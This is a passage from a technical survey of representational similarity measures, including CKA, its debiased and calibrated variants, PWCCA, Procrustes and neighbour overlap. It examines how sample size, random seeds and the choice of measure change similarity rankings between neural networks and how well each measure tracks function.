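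In simulations with up to 128 unrelated layers per model, the raw maximum CKA rose with depth, but the calibrated maximum stayed stable. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores, because this doesn't correct for the search over layers.

Calibrating the maximum can understate the similarity of the best layer pair. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold follows the largest baseline among all layer pairs, which need not belong to the pair with the highest score. Suppose the best layer pair scores 0.30 with a baseline of 0.02, while another pair in the same models has a baseline of 0.28 and a score no higher than 0.28. The threshold will be close to 0.28, and the calibrated maximum will fall to about 0.03. Calibrating only the best pair, chosen in advance, would have given about 0.29.

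Calibration can reorder models and alter trends with model size. Shi and colleagues predicted the order of calibrated scores among Pythia language models using the raw scores and thresholds that they forecast from each model's own activations. They could make a prediction in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct. A low calibrated maximum shows that the search over layers could have produced a similar score by chance, but it doesn't show that every layer pair is dissimilar.

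### Debiased CKA

The inflation of ordinary CKA comes from the diagonals of $K_X$ and $K_Y$. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself, so it is positive in both networks whether or not they are related. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two matrices without their diagonals and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it uses

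$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

and divides $H(K_X,K_Y)$ by $\sqrt{H(K_X,K_X)\,H(K_Y,K_Y)}$. Its chance baseline is exactly zero, and individual scores can be negative. In the simulations by Gröger and colleagues, it closely matched calibrated CKA.

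Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on real data by comparing two image classifiers with human brain recordings from fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and MEG, which tracks magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA rose across the classifiers' layers even when the brain responses were shuffled, so its ranking of the layers could not be evidence that the classifiers and brains responded similarly to the images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. When the responses were matched to the correct images, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG.

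The problem also affects language models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods for checking whether one model derives from another. Such checks often compare wide layers using few inputs, and ordinary CKA can then greatly overestimate similarity. Debiased CKA corrects this error.

Debiased CKA does not correct for missing units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that recording only $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ units from two larger populations multiplies the expected score by approximately

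$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}.$$

With 100 recorded units on each side, this factor is 0.84 when the effective dimension is 20 and 0.33 when it is 200. Too few units deflate debiased CKA most for high-dimensional networks, which can rank them too low. Too few inputs inflate ordinary CKA most for the same networks, which can rank them too high. Researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so missing units are mainly a problem for comparisons with brains.

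Chun and colleagues correct for both shortages by also leaving out products of a unit with itself. The correction assumes that the recorded units are a random sample from a larger population, which may be wrong for a complete layer. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with a real shared signal, the estimator stayed near its maximum, while calibrated CKA and debiased CKA gave similar, much lower scores.

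A small bias still remains. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance from a sample of units can be unbiased for all networks. They compare a network whose units all follow one pattern with a network whose units follow that pattern with probability $p$ and another pattern otherwise. The true CKA between the two networks is $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$, which is not a polynomial in $p$. The expected value of any estimator based on a fixed number of units is a polynomial in $p$, so it cannot equal the true CKA over a whole range of $p$.

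Xiong and colleagues also tested rankings directly, using four trained networks and recordings from three visual areas in each of two monkeys. They ranked all pairs by similarity using subsets of the data and compared the results with the full-data ranking. Increasing the number of inputs and units together recovered the full-data ranking best, and adding inputs alone eventually stopped helping. With little data, CKA recovered its full-data ranking less well than an unnormalised distance based on the same matrices. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to CKA's denominator, which also has to be estimated.

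### The size and noise of the training set

The number of *training* examples can also change a ranking, because it changes the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent datasets from the same source. In their simplest case, a linear network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units learns a linear rule from noisy examples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise.

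With $\alpha$ training examples per input dimension, the correlation between the two hidden representations is

$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}} & \text{for }\alpha>1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \text{for }\alpha<1.\end{cases}$$

For 200 input dimensions, it takes these values:

| Training examples | SNR of 1 | SNR of 5 |
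|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Reducing noise always makes the networks more alike, but adding training data sometimes makes them less alike. Similarity falls to zero at 200 examples, the interpolation threshold, where the network is just flexible enough to fit every example, including the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, two networks trained on 100 examples are slightly more alike than two trained on 220.

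The derivation assumes that the two training sets vary along the same directions. Independent samples do so only approximately, but simulations with 10,000 test inputs matched the derivation. Similarity also reached a minimum near the threshold in ReLU networks and in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, although it did not fall to zero in the ReLU networks.

Umar and Laio's results show that a change in ranking between networks trained on different amounts of data can be real, in which case calibration should not remove it. They don't show how CKA would rank the same networks, because Umar and Laio measured similarity by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its distance rank in the other.

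### What more test inputs would change

Disagreements that come from chance baselines should shrink as the test set grows. For the second pair in the worked example, about 25,000 inputs would lower CKA's chance baseline to 0.01. Ordinary and debiased CKA would then rank pairs almost identically, except when the pairs' scores were very close. A larger test set also reduces the effect of luck in a search over layers and the random reordering of nearly tied pairs.

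Adding inputs doesn't resolve differences that arise because CKA takes variance into account and CCA doesn't, or because CKA and Procrustes weight the same components differently. Nor does it make up for missing units or correct an unrepresentative choice of inputs. That choice matters in much the same way as the choice of vowel categories did in the speech study. According to *Contravariance Theory*, errors shrink with sample size under uniform sampling, but under biased sampling the scores converge to those of a reweighted version of the representation. RSA and CKA preserve this reweighting, while ridge regression can partly compensate for it, so the measures can still disagree however much data is used.

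Neighbour overlap responds differently to sample size because a fixed $k$ covers a smaller neighbourhood in a larger test set. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned images from 256 to 16,384 with $k=10$, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell less steeply between vision models and hardly at all between language models that differed only in random seed. Two pairs of models can therefore swap ranks as the test set grows, even though both pairs have the same chance baseline at every size. When Shi and colleagues raised $k$ to 100 and compared test sets with the same ratio of $k$ to $n$, the medians stayed within 4 per cent of those for $k=10$.

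## Do networks that differ only in random seed learn similar representations?

A random seed fixes a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. If two networks that differ in nothing else learn unrelated representations, it is hard to see why networks with different architectures would converge. Researchers therefore studied this universality question early, and by 2021 they had reached opposite answers using different measures. The experiments suggest that networks trained from different seeds share a few high-variance directions and differ in much of the rest. How similar two networks appear depends on how much weight a measure gives to the remaining directions.

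### Early answers from SVCCA and PWCCA

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) treat a layer as the subspace that its units' activation patterns span, so it doesn't matter which unit carries which pattern. They trained two small networks from different starting weights to compute four simple functions of one number. The most active units in the last hidden layers looked very different, but the leading SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the two representations held nearly the same information.

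They also trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and looked for directions that the networks shared. Restricting a layer of 512 units to the top 25 of these directions left the network's accuracy nearly unchanged, without retraining. They had to keep far more than 25 units to match this accuracy when they chose units at random or kept the most active ones. The directions shared across seeds therefore contain most of the information used for the task.

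An average over all directions can still be low. Kornblith and colleagues cite the same SVCCA paper as evidence that intermediate layers have *little* similarity across seeds. They also cite a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues, who searched for groups of units in two networks that could reproduce each other through linear combinations and found only very small groups in intermediate layers. Also in 2018, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio introduced PWCCA to make the average less sensitive to weak directions.

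A hypothetical layer shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the layer has 512 principal components in each of two networks trained from different seeds. The networks share 25 components exactly, each with variance 20, and the other 487 are unrelated, each with variance 1.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 25/512 ≈ 0.05 |
| NBS | 500/987 ≈ 0.51 |
| Linear CKA | 10,000/10,487 ≈ 0.95 |

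SVCCA would not help here. Its usual 99 per cent cut-off removes only nine of the small components, which leaves the score at 0.05.

### The layer-matching test

The layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 checks whether a measure rates each layer of one network as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Because the test only compares scores with each other, no one has to decide what counts as a high score. They used ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with ten layers, and left out the output layer.

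| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear predictivity | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |

Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11 per cent of the time. No cut-off value for SVCCA revealed the order of the layers.

Mean CCA did worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic error. Layer width is a likely cause. The first layers have 16 filters on a 32 × 32 grid, or 16,384 units, while the last convolutional layers have 2,304. For two unrelated layers of full rank, the mean squared canonical correlation is about $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of units in the wider layer and $n$ is the number of inputs, here 50,000 training images. A late layer would therefore score about 0.33 with an unrelated first layer but 0.05 with an unrelated late one. Such differences in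 chance scores can reverse rankings, and they have little to do with whether a measure should ignore variance.

The Transformer translation models fit this explanation. Their layers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues compared them on 75,804 tokens. Every measure beat guessing easily. They recorded activations at four places within each sublayer, and PWCCA found the right counterpart more often than linear CKA at three of them:

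| Where in the sublayer | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| After normalisation | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| After rescaling each channel | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| After the attention or feed-forward step | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| After adding the sublayer's input back | 87.0% | 73.6% |

The failure in convolutional networks therefore does not prove that CCA-type measures cannot identify corresponding layers, although the two experiments also differ in task and architecture.

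Networks trained from different seeds can pass the test without having very similar representations. A CKA of 0.4 between corresponding layers would be enough if all other pairs of layers scored 0.3. Passing does show that something specific to each depth recurs across seeds. In the convolutional networks, part of this may come from the architecture, because the layers differ in resolution and number of filters even before training.

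Kornblith and colleagues also examined what two networks trained from different seeds share. They took the principal components of one network and checked whether the other network's matrix of inner products acted on them in the same way. It did only for the largest components, which were far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the layer before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

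### Two BERT models, layer by layer

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested whether changing the seed alters a representation less than a large change in depth does. They used BERT, a Transformer language model with 12 layers of 768 units. For five pairs of models pre-trained with different seeds, they measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both.

Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network, so changing the seed mattered more than any change of depth. Under CKA, layer 7 was closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes fell in between, with a change of depth mattering more than a change of seed only when the layers were at least four or five apart.

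PWCCA's result here is compatible with its success on the translation models. Layer matching compares only distances *between* networks, while the BERT test compares those distances with distances *within* one network. A measure can therefore match a layer to its correct counterpart in another network even when that counterpart is farther away than every other layer of the original network.

Ding and colleagues suggest that small components cause the difference. Random starting weights add noise to these components, and layers of the same network, which pass the noise on to one another, share it more easily than two separate networks do. CCA-family measures may give these components too much weight.

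### Deleting principal components

A measure that ignores noise may also ignore useful information. To test this, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last-layer representation, starting with the smallest, and measured the distance between the result and the original. They counted a deletion as detectable once this distance exceeded the typical distance between networks trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components.

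| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

The probe is 80 per cent accurate on the intact layer, and guessing is 50 per cent accurate. The damage therefore removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, but CKA did not detect it because squaring the variances leaves small components with almost no influence on the score.

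CKA is about as high between two BERT models with different seeds as between one model and a copy without 97 per cent of its components. Someone who concludes from this score that the two seeds are alike would also have to conclude that the original and the damaged copy are alike.

However, the detection thresholds express each measure's sensitivity relative to its own distance between seeds, so a different set of seeds could shift them.

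### Comparing scores with functional differences

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with benchmarks. For each benchmark, they collected representations that varied in some respect and took the one with the highest accuracy on a chosen task as the reference. They measured every other representation's distance and accuracy gap from this reference. A good measure should give larger distances where the gap is larger. The table shows the Spearman correlations between distance and accuracy gap, averaged over layers or types of corruption where a benchmark has several.

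| What varies | Accuracy used | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
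| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed and layer, image classifier | Probe: 100 kinds of object | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer, image classifier | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed, image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

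PWCCA has no scores for the image classifiers because there were fewer images than units.

CKA has the highest correlation when depth varies, and PWCCA has the highest when components are missing or only the fine-tuning seed changes. Procrustes is close to the best measure in every case except the sentence pairs with numbers, where all the correlations are low. Ding and colleagues saw this consistency as a reason to prefer Procrustes.

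There is some variation between layers that the averages don't show. On the misleading sentence pairs, CKA has the highest correlation of the three measures at layers 6 and 7 (0.641 and 0.658). At the last layer, its correlation falls to 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes and 0.574 for PWCCA. A researcher who compared the measures at one middle layer could therefore rank them differently from one who used the last layer.

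Every measure failed on the smaller BERT models and on corrupted images, giving almost no indication of which networks would perform equally well on unusual inputs. These benchmarks are the closest to the original question because they compare networks trained separately from different seeds at the same layer. For the sentence pairs with numbers, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. For the 19 kinds of image corruption, Procrustes correlations ranged from −0.225 for altered contrast to 0.171 for shot noise, a kind of random speckle.

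Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. Accuracies varied less here than on the misleading sentence pairs, which leaves less variation to predict, and it may be harder to account for pre-training and fine-tuning seeds at the same time. The difference in accuracy may also be a poor criterion, because two networks with equal accuracy can fail on different inputs. Later studies have tested the measures against more detailed descriptions of behaviour.

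### Should corresponding layers look similar?

Layer matching and the BERT test both assume that the same layer should be similar across seeds. Ding and colleagues' own results qualify this assumption. The models in the fine-tuning benchmark all started from one pre-trained BERT and reached similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures detected part of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences alone. A measure that treated all seeds as identical would score perfectly on the BERT test but could not detect any of this difference.

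Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds therefore reflects real differences in function. The benchmarks do not show how much of it does, and PWCCA's weaker results when depth varies suggest that some of the sensitivity is noise.

The assumption about depth also has limits. When Kornblith and colleagues lengthened a convolutional network eightfold by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer. Classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through. Many layers in such a network do almost the same thing, so a measure's failure to tell them apart is not a meaningful error. In comparisons between networks of different depth, the extra layers of the deeper one fitted between the layers of the shallower one, so a layer's place in the sequence of processing matters more than its number.

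It is reasonable to expect corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds to match when the networks are fairly shallow and every layer changes the representation considerably. But this is still an assumption about what training does. If a measure fails the test, either the measure is poor or the layers really do differ, and the test cannot show which.

### Why more training data may not make seeds agree

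Even two seeds that compute exactly the same function can have different representations, because a later layer can undo an invertible change to an earlier one. Shi and colleagues work out what decides this change in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. With an encoder $E$ and an output layer $W$, the reconstruction of an input $x$ is

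$$\hat x = WEx .$$

Here the change replaces $E$ with $VE$, and replacing $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ undoes it. The reconstruction error alone therefore cannot determine the invertible matrix $V$, however many training examples there are.

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine how strongly $V$ stretches the code. If $\hat\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products between the input's coordinates, the weights change at the rates

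$$\dot E = 2W^\top\Gamma,\qquad \dot W = 2\Gamma E^\top,\qquad \Gamma=(I-WE)\hat\Sigma .$$

It follows that $EE^\top$ and $W^\top W$ always change by the same amount. Their difference, $C=EE^\top-W^\top W$, is the imbalance between the two layers, and it keeps its starting value $C_0$ throughout training.

At the lowest possible error, $E=V\hat U^\top$ and $W=\hat UV^{-1}$, where the columns of $\hat U$ are the leading principal directions of the training data. Substituting these into $C$ gives

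$$VV^\top-(VV^\top)^{-1}=C_0 .$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $C_0$ thus fixes an eigenvalue $\omega$ of $VV^\top$ through $\omega-1/\omega=\lambda$, or

$$\omega=\frac{\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+4}}{2}.$$

These values of $\omega$ are the factors by which the code stretches or shrinks the variance along different directions. With no imbalance, $\lambda=0$ and $\omega=1$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and −1 in a code with two dimensions, the factors are 1.62 and 0.62. Suppose that the test inputs vary equally in both directions, and that one seed stretches the direction that the other shrinks. Then

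$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2\cdot1.62\cdot0.62}{1.62^2+0.62^2}\approx0.67,$$

although both networks reconstruct every input identically.

Shi and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 2) that if the starting weights are independent, $C_0$ has a continuous distribution, and the code has at least two dimensions, then CKA between two fully trained runs is below 1 with probability one. The probability that CKA comes within a given distance of 1 has an upper limit that does not depend on the training data. More data can lead two runs to the same subspace, but the stretch factors still come from the starting weights.

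Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this freedom. Wherever the gradient of the penalised error is zero, $EE^\top$ equals $W^\top W$. The imbalance is then zero for every seed, and the CKA between two runs that reach the lowest penalised error tends to 1 as their training sets grow. Forcing the output layer to be the transpose of the encoder has the same effect. Very small starting weights have nearly the same effect, because they make $C_0$ small.

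Two runs of the autoencoder on the same data have codes that span the same subspace, so their mean CCA is 1 while their CKA is lower. This is the opposite of BERT, where the seeds looked similar under CKA and different under PWCCA. The autoencoder's code contains only the leading directions of the data, without the small, noisy components that may lower CCA scores in larger networks.

### Tests of the theorem

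Shi and colleagues first tested their predictions on linear autoencoders, with training sets from 256 examples up to the limit of unlimited data. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite size reached a CKA of 0.99, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. They chose the 0.99 threshold themselves because the theorem guarantees a shortfall but doesn't specify its size. Contrary to one detailed prediction, the average CKA shortfall at 65,536 examples did not match the value for unlimited data within its margin of error.

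They then trained image classifiers on 25,000 or 250,000 pictures from CIFAR-5m, a larger dataset in the style of CIFAR-10. The last part of each network turned its features into nine coordinates, then computed the output with a linear layer that could again undo an invertible change to those coordinates. These networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they are nonlinear and most used momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that does not conserve $C$.

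With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed, as predicted, on both the distances between inputs (after dividing by their mean) and each input's neighbours. This part of the theory should apply to other training methods too, because it concerns where the penalised error is lowest, not how training gets there.

Several other predictions failed:

- Without weight decay, the runs should not have agreed reliably on neighbours. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs did. A separate bound, which guarantees shared neighbours when the gaps between distances are large enough, covered at most 4.7 per cent of inputs, so it does not explain this agreement.
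- With momentum, small starting weights should have made agreement reliable with 250,000 images and brought it close to the level under weight decay. They did neither.
- With gradient flow in the last part of the network, starting it with small weights or with no imbalance should have made the runs agree reliably on distances. They did so in only one of four combinations of starting weights and dataset size.

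The last failure matters most for the original question. Shi and colleagues measured how much more two runs disagreed on distances in the nine coordinates than in the outputs, in standard deviations of the output disagreement. Under gradient flow from ordinary starting weights, the imbalance added 0.54 standard deviations to this excess with the smaller training set and 0.59 with the larger one. But runs that started with small weights or no imbalance still had an excess of about 3 standard deviations, which the imbalance could not explain. The mechanism in the theorem does operate in trained networks, but most of the disagreement between seeds in this experiment must have another source.

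## When does a disagreement show that a measure is unfit for a claim?

CKA and PWCCA led to opposite conclusions about networks trained from different seeds, but this alone doesn't show that either measure is faulty. Two measures can disagree because there are too few inputs, because they respond to different properties, or because one of them poorly tracks the property a researcher cares about. Three checks can separate these causes. They draw on several studies and are not an established protocol.

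### Three checks

1. Recompute both scores with more inputs and calibrate them against shuffled inputs. If the two rankings now agree, the disagreement was an estimation artefact.
2. If they still disagree, work out which differences between networks each measure ignores, and remove those differences from the data. If the rankings now agree, the measures were testing different properties.
3. State the claim, find evidence about it that does not depend on a similarity measure, and see whether either measure puts pairs of networks in the wrong order. A measure that does so is unfit for that claim, though it may be fit for another.

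The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, linear CKA between vision models stabilised at 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which responds mainly to close neighbours, needed 30,000. On the first check, ordinary CKA in Murphy and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers with brain recordings still rose across layers after shuffling, so the rise was an artefact.

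The second check explains why Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks much better than linear predictivity did in Bo and colleagues' study. The two measures allow different maps between networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* compared such maps on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. In every pair, a linear map reconstructed one layer from the other at least as well as a rotation with uniform scaling, which did at least as well as a rotation alone. This order is guaranteed because each set of maps contains the next. An untrained network can therefore be far from a trained one under rotations but close under linear maps, and both scores are correct.

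A researcher can test this kind of explanation by removing the suspected difference and comparing the measures again. If CKA and CCA agree once both networks' representations are whitened, their disagreement came from the variances. If CKA and neighbour overlap agree once ranks replace distances, their disagreement came from the sizes of the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise argues that a rise in one score does not imply convergence in every respect, so a researcher has to identify which relations between inputs the measure compares.

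### Changing CKA while a classifier keeps working

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, provide a case for the third check. They take a centred representation, choose a group of inputs, and move that group's activations by a distance $c$ in a direction $v$. The other inputs stay where they are. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$, its output does not change at all. But as $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

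$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay, $m$ is their mean activation vector, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors, and PR is the effective dimension of the original representation.

After a large move, one direction dominates the copy, so the copy's inner products depend almost entirely on which of the two groups each input belongs to. The first two factors in the formula multiply to $b$, the share of the original variance that lies between the groups, so the limit is $b\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. CKA ends up low whenever the split between the groups explained little of the original variance.

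By the same reasoning, NBS approaches $\sqrt b$. Mean CCA barely changes, because both versions have the same activations along every direction orthogonal to $v$. So with $p$ linearly independent units, at most one of the $p$ canonical correlations can fall below 1. The table assumes 64 units and an effective dimension of 10.

| Measure | One class moved ($b=0.05$) | One input in 10,000 moved ($b=0.0001$) |
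|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| NBS | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Mean CCA | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |

Davari and colleagues suggest using Procrustes alongside CKA because it is easier to interpret. But NBS, the similarity form of Procrustes, also collapses here, so using both would not protect against this particular change.

A test of the theory used 10,000 images and the last layer before the output of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving one class at a time in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes quickly lowered CKA to about zero, although a single linear classifier still labelled over 90 per cent of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the image moved much farther.

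A second test, on artificial data, is less convincing. It uses 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with the centres 1.1 apart. Moving one cube farther away lowered CKA to below 0.2. Davari and colleagues consider the local structure preserved, since no point moved relative to the others in its own cube. However, two points in the same cube are typically about 12.9 apart, so an offset of 1.1 hardly separates the cubes, and many points start with near neighbours in the other cube that they lose in the move. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel stayed high, but this is no advantage here, because that kernel gives almost any two distinct points a similarity near 0, and CKA would then be near 1 for almost any two datasets of this kind.

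Davari and colleagues also changed CKA by training. They continued to train the CIFAR-10 network with an objective that kept its outputs close to the original ones while pushing the table of CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.4 per cent after they made the first and last layers as similar as possible, 85.5 per cent after they did this for all layers, and 85.4 per cent after they made all layers as dissimilar as possible. They also produced tables that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In the network with similar layers, they found that training had moved part of one class away from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the objective did not require this.

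CKA can rank pairs of layers in the wrong order when the claim is that two layers are equally useful for classifying images. It is close to zero for the original layer and its altered copy, although the same classifier works on both. It is fairly high between the early layers of a trained network and those of an untrained one, but linear classifiers show that these layers are not equally useful. For a claim about the distances between inputs, CKA's low score for the altered copy is right, because the moved class is far from the others.

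Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA in general, since many applications may never involve such changes. They advise particular caution when researchers do not know or control how a model was produced, as with pre-trained models downloaded from the internet.

### Does any measure pass every test?

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures with outside evidence in six tests. One test correlates similarity with differences in accuracy, and another with differences in individual predictions. Three check whether models trained in the same way score as more similar to each other than to models trained differently, for example on partly random labels. The last checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get farther apart.

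No measure ranks first for every type of network. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranks first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity ranks first for vision models. It is a variant of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two neighbour lists. Measures based on neighbours also do well on graphs. Procrustes consistently ranks in the top half.

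The ranking of measures can change between tests even when the model and dataset stay the same. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, Jaccard similarity correlates at 0.54 with differences in the predicted probabilities, compared with 0.48 for CKA and −0.32 for PWCCA. But in the test that separates models by how many of their training labels were random, CKA scores 0.59 and Jaccard similarity 0.35. A good average rank is therefore weak evidence that a measure suits a particular claim. Apart from the comparison between layers, Klabunde and colleagues tested only last-layer representations, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully control what each model learns.

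*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses model families as the outside evidence. Its $d'$ values for 35 vision models are close to those in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. It also reports the probability that a pair of models from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families.

| Measure | Average $d'$ | Probability that the same-family pair scores higher |
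|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.81 |

Soft matching does clearly better than Procrustes on $d'$ but barely better on the probability. The probability matters more for rankings because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Wu and colleagues caution that the test relies on a human intuition that model families should form separate clusters, and that models from different families may instead converge. If they do, a measure that gives high similarity scores across families could be right but would fail the test. The results can help a researcher choose a measure for identifying a model's family, but they can't settle a dispute about convergence because the test assumes that the families differ.

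### Should researchers choose the measure that best tracks function?

Ding and colleagues' benchmarks reflect one position, that researchers should prefer the measure that best predicts what networks can do. Researchers can check function without a similarity measure, and function is often what they ultimately care about. Theory also gives a reason to expect similarity and function to be connected. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they contain the same information about every task that the input determines.

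The paper tests this by stitching, which means training a simple map from a layer of one network into the remaining layers of another. As the similarity of two layers approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept over 95 per cent of the original accuracy also approached 1. But stitching often worked when similarity was low, so representational similarity was enough for functional similarity but not necessary for it.

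Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain why networks that behave the same way can have different internal representations. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output is $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, and describe every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. In many of these solutions, the hidden layer also carries information irrelevant to the task, which the output weights cancel. This leaves so much freedom that they could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without worsening the network's performance.

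In other solutions, including those with the smallest total squared weights, the task and its data completely determine the inner products between the representations of inputs. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, and call those with less constrained inner products task-agnostic.

They then moved at random through equally good solutions and compared the hidden layers along the way. RSA scores between task-specific solutions of the same kind stayed constant, but scores that involved a task-agnostic solution fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. It was lowest when a task-specific network was used to predict a task-agnostic one, which contains extra information that the task-specific network lacks.

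Braun and colleagues also give a reason why networks might nevertheless end up with similar representations. Random noise in the weights does the least damage in certain task-specific solutions, so any pressure towards robustness to such noise favours them. Pressure towards robustness to input noise or towards better performance on new data does not favour these solutions.

Suppose two networks both reproduce two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. One uses weights of 1 throughout. The other multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1/3, then reverses this in the output layer. Their outputs are identical, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.72. If equally strong noise affects every weight, the resulting error is proportional to $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, apart from a small constant. This sum is 4 for the first network and 18.2 for the second, so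 noise causes about 4.6 times as much error in the second network.

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. Its predicted class stayed the same for every training image. In other networks, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no effect on the output. Each of these changes preserved the function exactly but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

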